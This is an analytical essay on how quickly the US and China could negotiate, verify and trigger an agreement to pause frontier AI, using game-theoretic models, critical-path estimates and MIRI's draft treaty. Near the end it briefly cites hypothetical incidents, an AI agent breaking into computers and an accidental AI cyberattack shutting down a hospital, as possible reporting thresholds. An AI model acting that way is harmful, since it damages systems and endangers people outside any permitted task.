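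Shared safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the simulations, a 36-month pause becomes 32% less risky if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game lowers it to 6.8%. This makes pausing more attractive and cheating less so, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to verify this research too, but there would still be a gain even if the cost of monitoring rose by up to 27%.

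Lengthening takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the date by less than a week, mainly because Gan keeps the follower six months behind and its initial catch-up time at twelve months in both cases. A slower takeoff gives governments more time to reach an agreement, but it would do little to make the agreement last.

Rivals that are nearly equal have much less time. A follower six months behind with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the agreement can't start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost would be enough, because it lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. If the countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and the outcome depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months' progress is decisive, the agreement again can't start.

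Parrack's nine-to-one ratio puts China between these cases and Gan's main example. With China's own research at a third of the leader's pace, another interpolation between Gan's cases would put the last supportable review at around month 6.

Countries that expect unequal shares of control also find it harder to cooperate. If the leader would win 60% of control in an open race, the last supportable review comes at month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more to gain from breaking it.

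Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than any of these agreements. The most direct way to extend them would be to limit the number of chips, since the response window shrinks only because computing power grows. Without that growth, the window would stay at twelve months.

### When the threat to restart fails

The chances of catastrophe in the game are much milder than in Gan's own scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of disaster and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. A race that dangerous makes the threat to restart hard to believe, even though one might expect the danger to make an agreement easier. With the other values unchanged, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting is better than that if there is any chance that the rival's breakout does not end in catastrophe. A government that discovered a breakout would then do nothing,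 so no amount of monitoring could deter one.

Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can be supported from then until month 10.4, a little over four months. Governments would have to get through the first six months without a credible threat, perhaps by relying on the fear of catastrophe alone.

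Lower risk doesn't solve the problem. In a scenario where a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the agreement can be supported only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### How far to trust these dates

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint that has not gone through peer review. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output. The central derivation is simple enough to reproduce by hand, and the choice of inputs is a much bigger source of doubt.

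Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration, so "month 18.9" is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The more dependable result is that the response window shrinks while computing power grows. This holds in every case he tries where there is a window.

The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, which is doubtful in Gan's example. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the follower passes the leader. But it then has nobody to learn from and advances at only 13% of the pace the leader could manage. When the leader restarts, it overtakes the follower and completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6, so the breakout isn't decisive if what matters is finishing first. The dates matter only if a temporary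 lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's computers.

Gan assumes a fixed response window of twelve months for the leader. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, and twelve months' progress were decisive, the last supportable review would move to month 12.4.

In Gan's model, inspectors never raise false alarms, and monitoring takes only money and effort. If the model also counted the secrets that inspections expose, as Coe and Vaynman do, governments would accept less monitoring. But the model also leaves out that governments have more to lose by cheating when they expect to renew an agreement repeatedly.

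### How a pause would end

Governments will want to know how a pause ends before they agree to start one. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for an agreement among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The paper distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the cap, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement.

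Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early.

A good condition for ending the cap should reflect whether AI has become safe to develop, preserve each country's freedom to change its mind, leave no doubt about when it has been met, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these aims in that order and notes that they often conflict. For example, a fixed end date is very easy to verify but could arrive while AI is still dangerous. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to build as fast as possible. On Gan's path, the takeoff after a 36-month pause would last only 3.6 months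 even without such preparations.

A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately. But a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable, and refuse to sign an agreement that let outsiders decide. The council could instead decide only whether researchers had solved specific problems that governments had chosen in advance, such as proving that an AI system meets certain safety requirements.

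Finke recommends combining these approaches. The agreement would run for a fixed period. At the start, it would create a new organisation to work out the conditions for safe AI development after that period. Negotiators would not have to settle the hardest scientific question before signing.

A fixed period would also help deter breakouts. In Gan's model, a secret advance pays off only if the follower can catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Catching up initially takes twelve months, so a one-year agreement would end before a breakout could succeed. If governments renewed it for a second year, catching up would take 8.61 months, so they would need inspections to deter cheating in the first few months of the new term.

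Countries could still withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country that had not signed was about to catch up. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly such a country could build a large enough data centre. The fastest construction so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That would cover the one or two months Gan allows for restarting. However, roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice.

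## Adding up the estimates and choosing what to prepare in advance

An AI agreement should take less time than the sum of the estimates for negotiation, trust, ratification, inspections and new hardware, which is more than a decade. Much of this work can happen at the same time, and some of the estimates already include parts of others.

### Counting each delay once

Oliver Guest forecasts four years from when alarm about AI spreads to when governments sign. This already includes a few months of hesitation before the talks, so adding the delay D would count those months twice. Guest also allowed for language models speeding up the talks, so subtracting all the time saved by AI tools would count some of that speedup twice.

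Trust mostly grows while governments negotiate, so adding time for it separately would count those months twice. A slowdown in AI makes the window longer, so it shouldn't also count as a reduction in the lead time.

The remaining steps depend on each other in different ways.

| Step | What it has to wait for | Could governments finish it before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a text | Nothing | Yes |
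| Settle the terms | Leaders who want a deal | Only if they want one early |
| Ratify | Settled terms | Only if they settle the terms early |
| Develop monitoring equipment | Nothing | Yes |
| Install it | Owners' consent or a legal order | Yes, each in its own country |
| Train inspectors | A rough idea of the rules | Mostly |
| Carry out the first inspections | Right of entry, inspectors and equipment | Only as trial visits |

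Project planners call the longest chain of steps that must follow one another the *critical path*. Its length is the lead time, L. In a simple version,

L = max(N + R, H) + I

where N is the time to negotiate, R the time to ratify, H the time to get monitoring equipment in place and I the time for the first inspections. Engineers can work on the equipment during the talks, so only the slower of the two counts.

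### Three kinds of agreement compared

The table applies this formula to three kinds of agreement. Every duration in it is an assumption. The windows show how much of a two-year head start remains if AI progresses at the recent rate, three times as fast, or ten times as fast.

| | Full treaty with new hardware | Informal agreement with inspections | Prepared agreement awaiting activation |
|---|---|---|---|
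| Negotiate or activate (assumed) | 48 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Ratify (assumed) | 12 months | None | Done beforehand |
| Get equipment in place (assumed) | 66 months | None | Done beforehand |
| First inspections (assumed) | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| **Lead time** | **72 months** | **18 months** | **3 months** |
| 24-month window | 48 months late | 6 months to spare | 21 months to spare |
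| 8-month window | 64 months late | 10 months late | 5 months to spare |
| 2.4-month window | About 70 months late | About 16 months late | About 2½ weeks late |

The full treaty would take 132 months if each step waited for the one before, but 72 if the hardware work ran alongside the talks. Even 72 months is much too long for any of the windows. The 66 months for new chips is also at the low end of the estimates.

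At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, the window is just under thirteen months. The informal agreement would then arrive more than five months late. It would also protect less than the treaty, because it would rely on inspections without new monitoring equipment.

The three-month estimate that makes the prepared agreement look like the clear best choice leaves out years of earlier work. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify the text before they were frightened enough to use it, and agreement among researchers alone would not be enough.

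### The chance of signing in time

Single figures for each step hide how uncertain they are. If we read Guest's median of four years and 90% interval of two to eight years as a lognormal distribution, the chance of a signature within t years is

P = Φ(ln(t/4)/σ), with σ = ln(8/4)/1.645 ≈ 0.42.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the median into a probability. For three years, ln(3/4) is −0.29. Dividing by 0.42 gives −0.68, and Φ(−0.68) is about 25%.

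The right-hand column of the next table replaces Guest's figures with an assumed median of 18 months and an interval of 9 to 36 months. This fits the initial guess of one to two years in the Bristol AI Safety Centre's follow-up to his forecast.

| Signed within | Guest's median of 4 years | Assumed median of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | About 0.001% | 3% |
| 1 year | 0.05% | 17% |
| 2 years | 5% | 75% |
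| 3 years | 25% | 95% |

The smallest of these probabilities depend more on the choice of a lognormal curve than on anything about diplomacy. A log-logistic curve, which looks similar but has thicker tails, can have the same median and 90% interval as Guest's forecast. It gives a 0.3% chance of signing within a year, more than five times the lognormal figure, and a 0.05% chance of signing within eight months, nearly fifty times the lognormal figure. We couldn't determine from historical data which curve is right that far from the median. The 17% estimate depends less on the choice of curve, since the log-logistic version of the assumed forecast gives 15%.

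An agreement also has to be signed early enough to complete the first inspections before the window closes. If the window is 24 months and those inspections take six, governments have to sign within 18 months. The chance of that is 50% under the assumed forecast and 1% under Guest's. Guest also estimates a 40% chance that the two countries negotiate seriously at all, which reduces these figures to 20% and 0.4%.

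If inspectors were ready to start and needed two months instead of six, the 20% chance would rise to about 27%. But in an 8-month window, the same inspectors would only raise the chance from almost nothing to about 0.2%, because the governments would still have to sign within six months.

The Bristol follow-up put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more. On Guest's curve, a 40% chance of a signature alone requires a window of about 3.6 years. A window that long may have been reasonable to expect in 2023, but it's hard to reconcile with the acceleration METR measured in 2026.

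### What each preparation would save

Suppose governments hesitate for six months after the alarm, negotiate for 18 and ratify for another six. Monitoring equipment is ready 30 months after the talks begin, and the first inspections take six months more. The whole process takes 42 months from the alarm. The table adds one preparation at a time, and the time each one saves is also an assumption.

| Preparation added | Assumed effect | Total time |
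|---|---|---|
| None | | 42 months |
| Drafted treaty text | Talks take 12 months, not 18 | 42 months |
| Pre-installed equipment | No wait for equipment | 30 months |
| Standing authority | No wait for ratification | 24 months |
| Trained inspectors | First inspections take 2 months, not 6 | 20 months |
| Agreed triggers | Hesitation lasts 1 month, not 6 | 15 months |
| Tested tools | Talks take 8 months, not 12 | 11 months |

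The drafted text saves no time until the equipment is in place, because everyone has to wait for the equipment anyway. After that, it brings an agreement sooner by shortening the talks. A government that funded only the cheapest preparation could therefore spend years on it without bringing an agreement any closer.

Even with all six together, reaching an agreement still takes 11 months, because the two sides have to bargain. That fits a 13-month window but not an 8-month one. To cut the time to three months, they would have to settle the terms in advance.

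*Pre-installed equipment* is probably the most expensive of the six. At an assumed $500 per sensor, equipping a million chips would cost $500 million. Governments could start by finding out where the chips are, which costs far less. Researchers at MIRI are optimistic that once secure monitoring exists, governments could retrofit it in one to two years to chips they were already tracking. The equipment will be useless if the rival government has had no chance to check it, or if companies have replaced the chips it was designed for.

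*Standing authority* means a law that lets a government order companies to comply, and admit inspectors, as soon as specified conditions hold. The United States passed its law implementing the chemical weapons ban in 1998, the year after the treaty took effect. An AI law could also let the government move privately owned chips into monitored buildings, with compensation for the owners. The greatest drawback may be that leaders could use these powers against domestic opponents. A court might block the law, or a new government might repeal it just before it was needed.

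*Trained inspectors* are cheaper. Two hundred of them at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year. The Bristol AI Safety Centre estimates that working oversight would take 6 to 12 months after an agreement took effect, but perhaps only 1 to 3 with preparation. Both figures are rough guesses. There are good precedents for starting early. The International Atomic Energy Agency existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments set up a commission for the comprehensive test ban in the year they signed the treaty. Even so, inspectors who train for years without access to real data centres may be unprepared for them, or the rival may refuse to let them in.

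*Tested tools* require staff time and computing power, and each side risks revealing how it negotiates. The tools may be out of date by the time anyone needs them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Drafting an agreement takes very little work. Four people at MIRI wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 articles with a commentary and historical precedents. They describe the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses.

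The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find, register and move these clusters. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training in about 12 days, so their owner could finish ten forbidden runs before the chips had to be registered. An appendix suggests earlier deadlines for large clusters, with 10,000 chips or more due on the first day and 1,000 due by day 10. Scher and colleagues warn that staged deadlines could give governments more opportunities to hide chips.

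A limit written in advance also goes out of date as algorithms improve. The draft limits training to a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, that much compute would be enough to train an equally capable model in about a year. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council, initially just the United States and China, approves it.

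That council is also the draft's weakest point. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours to inspectors both sides had approved in advance. But the council must agree unanimously to each of these inspections, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The chemical weapons ban doesn't give the inspected country a veto. Negotiators would probably spend much longer on the sentence requiring unanimity than on the rest of the inspection rules.

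Scher and colleagues also leave the exact definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring details to annexes that nobody has written. The draft could still save months, because negotiators find it easier to change a text than to start without one. But neither government helped write it, and they might ignore it.

### Triggers that fire too late or falsely

An agreement that takes effect only in a crisis needs a *trigger*, an event or measurement that both sides have accepted in advance as the signal to begin. Agreeing on a trigger costs little money, but it commits leaders to act on evidence they haven't seen yet.

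The speed-up factor is an obvious candidate, but it is slow to measure. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so in the shortest of the three windows the danger would arrive before the measurement was finished.

The measurement is also imprecise. Suppose the trigger is a speed-up of 2, and future measurements are about as uncertain as METR's. If the true figure is 2.2, there is a 27% chance that the measurement will be below 2 and the agreement will not begin. Lowering the trigger to 1.6 cuts that chance to about 2%. But then the agreement would begin about a third of the time when the true figure was only 1.5.

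How low to set the trigger depends on what each mistake costs. If a false alarm costs F and a missed one costs M, governments should act once the probability of danger exceeds

F/(F + M).

If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, acting is justified once the probability that the alarm is real reaches about 5%. People who wait until they are nearly sure will usually be too late.

False alarms do less harm when restrictions expire automatically, as with MIRI's 30-day emergency changes. Governments could also use two triggers, an early one for only sending in inspectors and registering chips, and a later one for stopping training. Repeated false alarms would still do harm, because officials who had seen two might ignore a third.

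American and Chinese officials have yet to define even a much simpler trigger. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents") that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He suggests a likely threshold would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts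 down a hospital.

All of these events happen after something has gone wrong. Waiting for one is acceptable for a hotline, but an agreement meant to prevent a disaster has to be in place beforehand.

### Whether to slow down first

Governments could avoid the problem of triggers by slowing AI down now and negotiating the details afterwards. Scher and colleagues support this because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which takes more intrusive inspections. Chips also keep spreading while governments wait, and some governments may build secret data centres. Waiting would therefore leave less time to coordinate and make verification slower.

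Finke makes a related point about the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no binding limits on emissions; governments added them in a later agreement. Ozone depletion was slow enough for that to work. An AI agreement could instead include restrictions from the start.

If the window is 8 months and the informal agreement takes 18, a halt has to last at least 10 months. MIRI estimates that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about 6 months, so a 10-month halt would probably have to be mutual. It would also have to come early, because the shortest window is 10 weeks and the informal halt to nuclear tests in 1958 took that long to arrange.

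The main objection is that a halt gives up the benefits of better AI and uses up political support before most people see a danger. If nothing bad happened, leaders might find it much harder to arrange another halt. This seems a good reason to wait if the window is 24 months, because the informal agreement then has six months to spare. An 8-month window leaves no time to wait for better evidence.

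### Signs that would change the estimate

Several developments would be good reasons to revise these figures:

- **A similar speed-up at a second company.** This would make it less likely that METR's result reflects something peculiar to Anthropic or its data. If the speed-up reached 3, only the prepared agreement would be in time.
- **A working incident channel.** A published threshold and a first honest warning would support the 18-month median. If the channel still has no threshold in a year, Guest's four years will look more realistic. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
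- **Written commitments.** According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached on military AI. Putting it in writing would be a small step, and adding a way to check it would be a much larger one.
- **A joint test.** Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists model testing among the subjects of the formal dialogue. If engineers from both countries tested a model or a monitoring device together, they would provide the first real evidence of how long this takes.
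- **More Chinese chips.** Bessent says that China has ordered few of NVIDIA's H200 chips because it is developing its own, Mint reports. A large independent supply in China would make chips harder to track.
- **A law that grants standing authority.** In November, a Democratic member of Congress called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and said it couldn't wait until 2027. A bill with enough votes to pass would shorten the American part of the critical path, even if talks with China had not begun.
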